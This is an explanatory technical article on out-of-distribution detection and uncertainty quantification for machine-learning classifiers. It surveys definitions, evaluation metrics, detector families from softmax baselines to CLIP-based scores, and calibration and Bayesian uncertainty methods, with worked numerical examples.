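# Out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty quantification: the research field and its slow adoption in deployed systems

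## What do "out of distribution" and "uncertain" mean?

Out-of-distribution detection is the study of how to recognise inputs unlike a machine-learning model's training data. Uncertainty quantification, a related field, aims to measure how much each of a model's predictions can be trusted. Both address a weakness of classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. A classifier assigns one of those classes to any input, usually with a probability, which can be high even when the answer is nonsense. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits. On average, the network gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%.

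Research on out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty quantification has grown large, but its use in deployed systems seems to have lagged. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) noted that machine-learning systems in practice rarely checked incoming data for signs of change. Whether that is still true, and whether it is a mistake, depends partly on what the terms mean, because several quite different tasks have similar names.

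### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a classifier is trained on reasonably sharp photographs of cats and dogs and can answer only "cat" or "dog". It is then given a blurred photograph of a cat, one of an animal from behind that could be either, and one of an aeroplane.

Statisticians treat training data as a sample from a distribution, an unknown rule that determines how often each kind of picture appears and with which label. An input from the same distribution is in-distribution (ID), and one from a different distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD). Most models rely on the closed-world assumption that every input after training will be ID.

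Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. Under covariate shift, their appearance or frequency changes but the correct label for each stays the same, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. The blurred cat is an example, since it is still a cat. Under semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes the model never learned, like the aeroplane, for which both available answers are wrong. The animal seen from behind need not be OOD, since the training set may contain many such photographs, and people probably disagreed about how to label those too.

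A detector usually should not flag the blurred cat, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey whose terms much of the field has adopted. Engineers generally want a classifier to handle blurred images, so mainstream OOD detection looks for semantic shift and leaves covariate shift to research on robustness. But the survey also offers a broader definition, under which an OOD input is one to which the model cannot, or by design should not, extend its predictions. A maker of medical software, for example, may want a model to reject every image that deviates from the training data, including blurred ones. Whether an image counts as OOD can therefore depend on the application.

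The definition is even harder to apply to large pretrained models. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can sort pictures into any classes a user types in, and its training data already cover a vast range of subjects. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that defining OOD as "unlike the training data" is then no longer useful. Researchers working with CLIP instead call an image OOD if it belongs to none of the classes on the user's list. A picture of an aeroplane is OOD for a user who typed "cat" and "dog", even if CLIP was trained on many pictures of aeroplanes.

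Researchers also grade unfamiliar inputs by how much they resemble the training data. Near OOD inputs resemble it closely and far OOD inputs hardly at all. For the pet classifier, a fox is near and the aeroplane is far. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier of apes and bears, for which a meerkat is near and a house number is far. They find the word "near" misleading, because an ape of a breed missing from the training set is nearer still. Such an ape may well cause trouble more often in practice than a meerkat would, but tests of OOD detectors seldom include anything like it.

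### The neighbouring tasks

OOD detection overlaps with four other lines of research that developed largely separately from it. Yang and colleagues distinguish the five by which kind of shift each is meant to detect, whether the familiar data form one class or several, whether the system must also classify familiar inputs, and whether it sees all the data at once.

| Task | Shift to catch | Familiar data | Must it also classify familiar inputs? |
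|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection, sensory | Covariate | One notion of "normal" | No |
| Anomaly detection, semantic | Semantic | One notion of "normal" | No |
| Novelty detection | Semantic | One class or several | No |
| Open-set recognition | Semantic | Several classes | Yes |
| OOD detection | Mainly semantic | Usually several classes | Yes, with some exceptions |
| Outlier detection | Either | The majority of a given dataset | No |

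Sensory anomaly detection finds objects of the right kind whose surface differs, such as scratched parts on a factory camera. Novelty detection finds objects of a new kind, as when a filter accepts any pet and rejects everything else without identifying the pet. Semantic anomaly detection is formally the same problem, but people who use the term "novelty" tend to treat the new items as material for further learning rather than as faults or fraud. If the filter must also tell cats from dogs, the task becomes open-set recognition or OOD detection. Outlier detection, unlike the others, has no separate training stage. An example is cleaning a folder of pet photographs before training and finding three aeroplanes in it.

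Open-set recognition and OOD detection differ mostly in how researchers conventionally set up their tests. Open-set researchers split a single dataset, for example training on six of the ten handwritten digits and keeping four as unknowns, while OOD researchers train on one dataset and take the unknowns from others. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) ran methods from each field on the other's tests and found that methods that did well on one field's tests tended to do well on the other's. Miyai and colleagues searched the leading conferences and journals for open-set papers built on models such as CLIP, found none up to June 2024, and concluded that OOD detection had absorbed the topic.

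Definitions of these terms vary. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) confine open-set recognition to new classes within the same domain and describe anomaly detection as a matter of perceptual oddities, which leaves out semantic anomalies. Wang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in the labels that go with given inputs while the inputs stay the same, which many statisticians would call concept drift. The aeroplane would not count as semantic shift under this definition, because it is a new kind of input. Comparing two papers on "semantic shift" therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

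### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice, comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. The animal photographed from behind is a typical example, because ten thousand more rear views would only confirm that about half of such animals are cats. More data of the same kind does not reduce this uncertainty, but *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both sorts of uncertainty together, notes that measuring an additional feature can. Here, a photograph of the same animal from the front would be enough.

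Epistemic uncertainty comes from not having seen enough data to settle on one model. Suppose the training set has only three pictures of hairless cats. Several models could fit those three equally well but give different predictions for a fourth, and training on more pictures of hairless cats would bring their predictions closer together. Someone who knew the exact probability of each label for a given picture would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if the probabilities were 50% cat and 50% dog.

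The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is described. A coin toss looks random, but a physicist who knew the coin's exact state as it left the hand could predict the result better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses this example to argue that the distinction is clear only within a particular model of the situation. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object more strongly that researchers have used the two words for many different quantities. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for both the randomness in the process that generates the data and the uncertainty that would remain in a model's predictions after unlimited training. These can differ because the model may rest on wrong assumptions about the process. They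 have defined "epistemic" in terms of density, information and variance.

The classifier lacks knowledge of aeroplanes in the everyday sense, so one would expect its epistemic uncertainty to be high and to reveal that the aeroplane is out of distribution. But a real network produces only an estimate of that uncertainty, which is not guaranteed to rise for unfamiliar inputs. Jaeger and colleagues compared a measure commonly associated with each kind of uncertainty. The "aleatoric" measure generally did better on familiar test images, as theory suggests. Theory also suggests that the "epistemic" measure should do better on shifted images, but it did not.

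### Strange inputs, wrong answers and drifting streams

Flagging an unusual input and predicting whether the classifier's answer will be wrong are separate problems, and Hendrycks and Gimpel posed them separately in 2016. They coincide for the aeroplane, because any answer is wrong, but differ for the other two pictures. If the classifier labels the blurred cat "dog", an error detector should flag it, but a detector of new classes need not, because cats are a known class. If the classifier labels a cat of an unfamiliar breed "cat", an error detector should not flag it, because the label is correct even though the animal is unusual.

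Jaeger and colleagues think that much of the literature has confused the two. Papers on OOD detection commonly begin with the goal of catching a classifier's failures, but then test whether a method can tell one dataset from another. Under that test, a method gets credit for accepting a familiar image even if the classifier got it wrong. They propose scoring methods against the classifier's actual mistakes wherever a classifier exists. The argument seems right for systems whose purpose is correct classification. As they acknowledge, it has less force in anomaly detection, where there may be no classification task and the user wants to know about the strangeness itself.

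Drift monitoring compares batches of recent inputs or outputs with earlier ones, rather than judging single inputs. Rabanser and colleagues treated it as a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, and tried it with batches of between 10 and 10,000 images. In one of their simulated shifts, they removed a share of the images of one class, so the remaining images were all familiar but the mixture had changed. Applied to the pet classifier, drift monitoring could detect that dogs had fallen from half of all uploads to a tenth, but it would almost certainly miss one aeroplane among 10,000 pets. Rabanser and colleagues state that their tests capture the overall shift and cannot determine whether any given image is in or out of distribution.

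Rabanser and colleagues observe that distributions change all the time, often harmlessly, so a detected drift does not necessarily mean that anything has gone wrong. They suggest having someone label the new images that look most typical of the change, then checking whether the classifier gets them right.

### Scores, thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

Detectors work in very different ways, but nearly all give each input a single number, called an OOD score, which the system compares with a threshold. If a higher score means a stranger input (some papers reverse the scale), the system accepts inputs below the threshold and flags those above it. A lower threshold catches more aeroplanes but also wrongly flags more cats.

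To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Suppose three pet photographs score 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40, and three unfamiliar pictures score 0.30, 0.60 and 0.70. The unfamiliar picture scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.30 and 0.40, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. The AUROC also depends on how different the OOD inputs are from the ID inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their baseline detector on a program trained to tag parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text. It reached 0.80 at telling tweets from newspaper prose, but only 0.61 for blog posts, which read more like a newspaper.

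FPR95 instead uses a fixed threshold, set so that the system accepts 95% of ID inputs, and measures the share of OOD inputs the system also accepts. If the threshold lets through 950 of 1,000 familiar images and 600 of 1,000 unfamiliar ones, FPR95 is 60%. Lower is better. The abbreviation stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", which can be confusing because "positive" here means familiar. The false positives are therefore the aeroplanes the system accepts, not the false alarms, which are the 50 pets it flags.

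The two figures can give very different impressions of the same detector. For example, 949 of the familiar images might score lower than every unfamiliar one, while the other 51 score higher than 600 of the unfamiliar ones and lower than the remaining 400. The AUROC is then about 0.97, which sounds excellent. But FPR95 is 60%, because the system must accept 600 unfamiliar images to accept the 950th familiar one. Neither figure depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, though their rarity greatly affects how burdensome the alarms are.

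### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains that if a well-calibrated model gives a label a probability of 30% on many inputs, about 30% of those inputs should have that label. Suppose the pet classifier gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right. The model is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

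Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. The usual recipe, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) took as its main measure, sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, acc is the share of them that are right and conf is their average confidence. Add to the 100 answers above another 900 at 60% confidence, of which 585, or 65%, are right. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.065, or 6.5 points. A related figure, the maximum calibration error, keeps only the worst bin, which here is 20 points, and suits uses where one badly wrong region matters more than the average.

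Binning can make a model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose one bin holds 100 answers at 85% confidence, of which 95 are right, and 100 at 95% confidence, of which 85 are right. Each group is off by ten points, but the errors cancel, so the bin shows 90% confidence, 90% accuracy and no gap. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns of this problem. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the result also depends on the number of bins and how the answers are spread across them, and uses a procedure that chooses the number of bins from the data. Small differences in ECE between two papers probably mean little unless both used the same binning.

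A well-calibrated model's confidence may not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A classifier that gives 80% confidence for every picture and is right 80% of the time has no calibration error, but its confidence can't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. A poorly calibrated model can also separate them perfectly. If every right answer has 99% confidence and every wrong one has 98%, a threshold between the two filters out all the mistakes, even though the answers given 98% confidence are never right. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that anyone who only wants to filter out doubtful cases needs confidence scores that rank right answers above wrong ones, and that calibration matters when a person will read the score as a probability. A model that is well calibrated on pictures of cats and dogs may also be poorly calibrated on pictures of aeroplanes.

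In selective prediction, a model abstains when its confidence score is too low and passes the input to a person or another system. Researchers judge the method by coverage (the share of inputs the model answers) and risk (the error rate among those answers).

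## How do detectors decide that an input is unfamiliar?

A neural-network classifier turns an image's pixels into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, called features. Its final layer turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Detectors differ mainly in which of these stages they take their OOD score from and in whether they require retraining the network.

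### Scores from the logits

If the logits for $K$ classes are $z_1, \dots, z_K$, softmax gives class $k$ the probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 baseline flags an input if the largest of these probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability, is too low. They attributed neural networks' inflated confidence to the exponential function, which grows so fast that a small rise in one logit can change the probabilities substantially. A threshold can still work, because it only requires unfamiliar inputs to get lower top probabilities than familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained one network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on pictures of scenes that belonged to none of them. The average top probability for the scenes was 72%, far too high for images outside all ten classes, but it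 was still low enough relative to the familiar images to separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.95.

Softmax, however, keeps only the differences between logits and discards their overall size. Suppose the pet classifier gains a third class, rabbits, and gives one picture the logits (4, 1, 0) and another (14, 11, 10). The top probability is about 0.94 for both, because adding 10 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. So if a network tends to give familiar pictures larger logits overall, the top probability can't reflect it.

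The simplest remedy is to skip softmax and use the largest logit, which is 4 for the first picture and 14 for the second. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed this maximum logit score for a slightly different reason. With hundreds of classes, many look alike, and softmax divides the probability among them. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives a dog a logit of 10 for each of four similar breeds and 0 for everything else. Its top probability is only about 25%, so the baseline may flag an ordinary dog whose breed is hard to tell, but the maximum logit is still 10. The score also suits classifiers that can attach several labels to one image, for which softmax makes little sense.

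The energy score uses all the logits but keeps their overall size. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j},$$

leaving aside an optional temperature, and flag inputs whose energy is high. The two pet pictures have energies of −4.07 and −14.07, so a threshold can separate them. In a real case from the same paper, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a familiar photograph a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

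The two scores are related by $\log p_{\max} = z_{\max} + E(x)$. Familiar inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy, so part of the signal cancels when the softmax score adds the two.

Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is theoretically aligned with how probable an input is under the training distribution. That claim seems too strong for an ordinary classifier. Its training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding 10 to every logit of an image would leave the loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't require familiar images to have large logits, even if they often do.

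The energy score and the maximum logit are usually close. The sum in the energy formula can raise the score above the largest logit by at most $\log K$, and it approaches that limit only when many logits are close to the largest. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) found that some of the other high logits also carry useful information, but which ones do varies between models. Their method therefore selects these logits for each model and combines them with the maximum.

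ODIN keeps softmax but changes what goes into it. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, make two changes. They divide every logit by a temperature $T$, often as high as 1,000, before applying softmax. They also nudge each pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the top probability:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(-\nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}(x;T)\bigr),$$

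where $\hat y$ is the predicted class. The detector then runs the altered image through the network and compares its top probability with the threshold. The nudge tends to raise the score of familiar images more than that of unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap.

Temperature matters because logits far below the top one barely affect an ordinary softmax score. The logits (5, 2, 2) and (5, 2.7, −10) both give a top probability of about 0.91. At a temperature of 1,000, the score depends almost entirely on how far the top logit is above the average of all the logits, and the second set scores higher, at 0.3353 against 0.3340. A threshold between those scores can separate the two sets, even though the gap is small. Changing the temperature cannot separate (4, 1, 0) from (14, 11, 10), which have equal scores at every setting.

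ODIN needs access to the network's gradients and a second pass through the network for every image. The original version also needs sample outliers to choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset for this, although they report that the choice of tuning images made little difference. Someone deploying a classifier often has no such images, and *Generalized ODIN* (2020) searches for $\varepsilon$ without them.

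### Distances between features

Training a network to separate cats, dogs and rabbits doesn't require its logits to keep much other information, but its features may retain more. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) therefore measures how far an input's features lie from those of each familiar class.

They first run the training images through the network and average the features of each class, which gives a centre $\mu_c$ for cats, another for dogs and so on. They then compute a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how much the features typically vary around these centres and which of them vary together. For a new input with features $h$, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre,

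$$\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c),$$

and the detector flags inputs for which it is large. The covariance matrix makes the distance relative to the usual spread. Suppose there are only two features, uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. A picture three units from the cat centre along the first feature has a squared distance of 1, which is unremarkable. One that is three units away along the second has a squared distance of 9.

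The method assumes that each class's features follow a multivariate bell curve and that all the curves have the same shape. Lee and colleagues point out that the correct class probabilities would then take exactly the form of softmax. They conclude that a softmax classifier's features might follow such curves, which is a reasonable guess but not a logical consequence. A later team ran a standard normality test on a network's features and found that no such curve fitted them.

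The published detector also nudges the input's pixels, as ODIN does, and computes the distance at several layers of the network. It adds up these distances using weights that a small logistic regression learns from validation data. In one test with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, these two additions raised the share of house-number images detected as unfamiliar from 55% to 96%.

The team that ran the normality test, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid the assumption altogether. They store the features of all the training images, each scaled to length one. They scale the features of a new image in the same way, sort the stored ones by distance from it, and use the distance to the $k$-th nearest as the score:

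$$r_k(x) = \lVert h^{*} - h_{(k)} \rVert.$$

For CIFAR-10 they used $k = 50$. A fairly large $k$ reduces the effect of a single stray image. If the pet photographs included one aeroplane by mistake, then with $k = 1$ every similar aeroplane would look familiar. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, so choosing it required no outliers.

Scaling the features was essential, because distances between an ordinary classifier's unscaled features worked poorly. Detection improved further when Sun and colleagues used contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. The method's main drawback is the storage it needs. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with 512 features each, the detector must store 25.6 million numbers. Search is less of a problem, since approximate algorithms can search billions of entries in milliseconds.

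Some unfamiliar inputs stand out in the features but not in the logits, and for others it is the reverse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine both by inventing a logit for an extra class that the network never had. *In or Out?* (2023), a critique of how researchers test detectors, sets out the steps. First, find the directions in feature space along which the training features mainly lie. For a new input, measure the length of the part of its feature vector that points outside those directions, called the residual. Multiply this by a constant,

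$$z_0 = \alpha\,\lVert h^{\perp}\rVert, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_i \max_k z_k(x_i)}{\sum_i \lVert h_i^{\perp}\rVert},$$

where the sums run over the training images, so that the new logit is about as large as the real ones. Then add $z_0$ to the list of logits and apply softmax. The probability of the invented class is the OOD score.

Suppose the largest logit averages 10 on the training images and the residual averages 5, so $\alpha$ is 2. An image with logits (10, 7, 6) and a residual of 5 gets an invented logit of 10 and a score of 0.48. If the residual is 7 instead, the invented logit is 14 and the score is 0.98. Ranking inputs by the ViM score is equivalent to ranking them by $z_0 + E(x)$, which is the energy score plus a penalty for unusual features.

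### Training with outliers

All of these methods work on a finished classifier. Retraining allows a more direct approach, in which developers show the network examples of what it should not recognise. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), the training data include a second collection of inputs, the outliers, and the loss has a second term for them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}(f(x'))\bigr].$$

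The first term is the usual classification loss on familiar inputs, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second. For a classifier, the outlier loss is normally

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x'),$$

which is smallest when all classes get the same probability. If one of the outliers is a picture of a lorry and the network gives it the logits (4, 1, 0), the loss is 2.40. With a third of the probability on each of cat, dog and rabbit it would be 1.10. After training, the detector can use the maximum softmax probability as before. The hope is that a network trained to be unsure about lorries and furniture will also be unsure about aeroplanes. The outliers used in training must not overlap with those used for testing, or the test would show only that the network had memorised them.

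Liu and colleagues use outliers to shape the energy score. Their extra loss penalises familiar inputs whose energy is above one margin and outliers whose energy is below another:

$$\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2 + \max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2.$$

With margins of −10 and −5, for example, a pet photograph with an energy of −7 adds 9 to the loss, and a lorry with the same energy adds 4. Unlike the ordinary classification loss, this one depends on the overall size of the logits. The outliers came from a collection of 80 million small web images, after removal of any that also appeared in the familiar datasets.

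A third option is to add an "unknown" class to the classifier, train it on the outliers, and use its probability as the OOD score. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) recommends this method as a standard point of comparison, partly because it is so simple, and disputes earlier claims that it doesn't work well. One difficulty is that a single class must cover everything from lorries to sofas. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) instead gives the outliers several classes and adds up their probabilities. If a picture gets 30% for "vehicle", 25% for "building", 15% for "furniture" and 30% for "dog", no outlier class scores higher than "dog", but together they total 70%. This suits dermatology, where developers often have labels for the rare conditions they use as outliers.

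These approaches are more similar than they look from their formulas. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that a network that perfectly minimised the energy loss would rank inputs in the same order as a two-way classifier trained to separate familiar images from outliers. The choice of outliers probably matters at least as much as the choice of loss. In *POEM* (2022), a method for selecting informative outliers, replacing an added class with the energy loss improved FPR95 on one dataset by only about two percentage points.

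Developers without suitable outliers can generate their own. Lu and colleagues describe a method that trains a classifier alongside an image generator. The generator produces images from the sparse edges of the training data, and the loss trains the classifier to be uncertain about them. Other methods change training without using outliers. LogitNorm, for instance, holds the length of the logit vector constant during training, so the network can't become more confident just by making all its logits larger.

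### Modelling the inputs themselves

It may seem odd to start from a classifier at all. A generative model can estimate $p(x)$, the probability density of the input itself, and a detector can flag inputs for which it is low. This requires a separate model but no labels. One common type, the normalising flow, learns a reversible function $g$ that turns images into points from a simple distribution $p_Z$, such as a bell curve. The log-likelihood of an image is then

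$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z\bigl(g(x)\bigr) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first part measures how typical the resulting point is, and the second corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes space around the image.

Likelihood has been a disappointing score in practice. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that likelihood alone could not identify images like those in the training set, apparently because the models had captured low-level pixel statistics rather than what the pictures showed. Researchers have since looked for corrections, and one method in Lu and colleagues' survey supplements likelihood with an estimate of how many dimensions the model's data occupy around the image. This helps because a region can have very high density but be so thin that it contains almost no probability, so a high likelihood there doesn't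 make the image typical.

Other detectors measure how well a model can reconstruct an input, rather than how likely the input is. A diffusion model, for example, learns to remove noise from images. The detector adds noise to a new picture, has the model restore it, and measures how far the result is from the original. A model trained only on pets should restore a cat well and an aeroplane badly. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already tried a simpler form of this in 2016, adding a component that reconstructed the classifier's input. It beat their softmax baseline on only some tasks.

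### Detectors built on CLIP

CLIP removes the need to train a classifier. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space, where an image should be close to a description of it. The best-known detector built on CLIP is maximum concept matching (MCM), from 2022, which Miyai and colleagues describe as a crucial baseline.

The user types the names of the familiar classes, and the text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into a vector for each one. The image encoder does the same for the new picture. The detector then computes the cosine similarity $s_k$ between the picture and each phrase, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Softmax turns these into

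$$\text{MCM}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature, and the detector flags the picture if the result is low. Suppose a cat has a similarity of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.20 to "dog", while an aeroplane has 0.18 and 0.17. With $\tau = 1$, the scores are 0.525 and 0.5025. A temperature of 0.1 spreads them out to 0.73 and 0.52. The cat matches one phrase distinctly better than the other, and the aeroplane matches both about equally badly.

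MCM is the 2016 baseline with similarities in place of logits, and it has the same weakness: a picture with similarities of 0.15 and 0.05 would get the same score as the cat. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) states that MCM generally works better than the plain maximum for CLIP, the reverse of the result for classifiers with many classes, and credits the softmax denominator, which brings in the other classes. Some pictures may also match almost any phrase better than other pictures do, and comparing phrases would cancel that out. MCM can't be applied directly to SigLIP, a similar model, because SigLIP scores each phrase separately without softmax.

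Many later methods add phrases for things that should count as unfamiliar. If the list of class names also includes "aircraft" and the aeroplane image has a similarity of 0.29 to it, then at a low temperature hardly any probability is left for the pets. It is hard to guess which unfamiliar things will appear, so NegLabel searches a large vocabulary for words far in meaning from the user's classes, while EOE uses a language model to suggest some. AdaNeg adjusts its stand-ins for the unfamiliar while the system is running, using the unfamiliar images the system receives. Typing "not a photo of a cat" works poorly, so CLIPN trains a second text encoder on a large set of captioned images to represent "no".

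Developers can tune the phrases if they have a few familiar images, usually one to 16 per class. LoCoOp does this by treating the background of each training picture as an outlier, so the sofa behind a cat becomes an example of something that is not a cat. GalLoP instead uses the regions that show the cat.

GL-MCM, published in a journal in 2025, adds a second MCM score computed on local regions of the image, which should help with details that the whole-image score misses. Local-Prompt, also from 2025, tunes on a few familiar images and includes phrases for unfamiliar ones.

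### Choosing and combining scores

Access to the model limits which detectors an engineer can use. A company that trained its own network can use nearly all of the families above, while one that rents a classifier and receives only probabilities can use little besides the 2016 baseline.

| Method | Read from each input | Needed beforehand | Retraining | Sample outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Probabilities | Familiar inputs to set a threshold | No | No |
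| ODIN | Logits and gradients | The same | No | For tuning, in the original version |
| Maximum logit, energy | Logits | The same | No | No |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | Features and labels of the training data | No | No |
| Nearest neighbours | Features | Stored features of the training data | No | No |
| ViM | Features and logits | Training features and final-layer weights | No | No |
| Outlier exposure, energy training, "unknown" class | Probabilities or logits | The training data | Yes | Yes |
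| Likelihood | The raw input | Unlabelled training data | A separate model | No |
| MCM | Image and text vectors | Names of the familiar classes | No | No |

Even after that, several scores usually remain, and none is best on every dataset. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, compared 28 scores and found that some were largely redundant while others captured different information. They tried four ways of combining scores. The simplest is a majority vote, in which each detector has its own threshold and a tie counts as unfamiliar. Another counts the familiar images whose scores are all no higher than the new image's. If 97% of familiar images have both an energy and a Mahalanobis distance no higher than the new image's, the detector would probably flag it.

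Combining scores means choosing a combination without knowing what unfamiliar inputs will look like. Novello and colleagues suggest using other data as a stand-in for those inputs, an idea borrowed from outlier exposure.

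## How do models put a number on their uncertainty?

Uncertainty methods, unlike OOD detectors, are meant to be useful even when every input resembles the training data. The methods that need the least computation adjust the probabilities of a single trained network. Methods that need more computation compare the predictions of several networks that fit the training data about equally well.

### Temperature scaling

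Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number $T$ before softmax, as ODIN does, but here the aim is calibration. Developers take some held-out familiar images with known labels and choose the $T$ that minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p_{y_i}(x_i;T),$$

where $p_{y_i}$ is the probability of the correct label. For an overconfident network, the best $T$ is above 1. The logits (4, 1, 0) give a top probability of 0.94 at $T=1$ and 0.74 at $T=2$. The predicted class stays the same, because division by a positive number leaves the logits in the same order. The method takes one training run, a brief fit of one number, and one forward pass per input, meaning that the input goes through the network once.

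Temperature scaling uses the same $T$ for every input, so the network still classifies an aeroplane with logits (4, 1, 0) as a cat with 74% confidence. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 uncertainty methods, most of them on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Temperature scaling greatly reduced the calibration error there, but it was no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than a network without it.

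### Averaging over plausible models

Ordinary training produces one setting of the network's weights, although many other settings would fit the data about as well. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over settings $\theta$. It starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, which the training data $D$ turn into a posterior, $p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$. The prediction is an average over that posterior:

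$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x,\theta_m).$$

Where the plausible models disagree, as they might about a hairless cat, the average will be less confident than most of them.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network with millions of weights. *From Aleatoric to Epistemic* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common workaround called variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution fitted to be as similar to it as possible. If the simpler distribution is a separate bell curve for each weight, training has to fit a centre and a width for each one, twice as many numbers as in an ordinary network. Training still takes one run, but each prediction takes $M$ forward passes, each with weights freshly drawn from that distribution.

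The Laplace approximation puts a bell curve around the weights of an ordinary trained network. The curve is narrower where the loss rises more sharply around those weights. If the loss near the best value $\theta^*$ of one weight rises as $\tfrac12 h(\theta-\theta^*)^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, the variance is $1/h$. A curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, so the data determine that weight fairly precisely, while a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. Engineers often apply the method only to the last layer. They train the network once and then measure the curvature. Each input goes through the earlier layers once, and only the last layer, which takes little compute, is repeated with sampled weights.

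Monte Carlo dropout trains a single network with dropout, a common technique that switches off a random selection of the network's internal activations at each training step. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but here they leave it on and run each input through the network $M$ times, getting a slightly different answer each time. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) sets out the calculation for a model that predicts a quantity. On each pass, the network outputs a predicted value and a variance. The mean of the variances is the aleatoric estimate, and the variance of the predicted values is the epistemic estimate. For example, if three passes put a cat's age at 4, 5 and 6 years, with variances of 1, 1 and 4, the aleatoric estimate is 2 and the epistemic estimate is 0.67.

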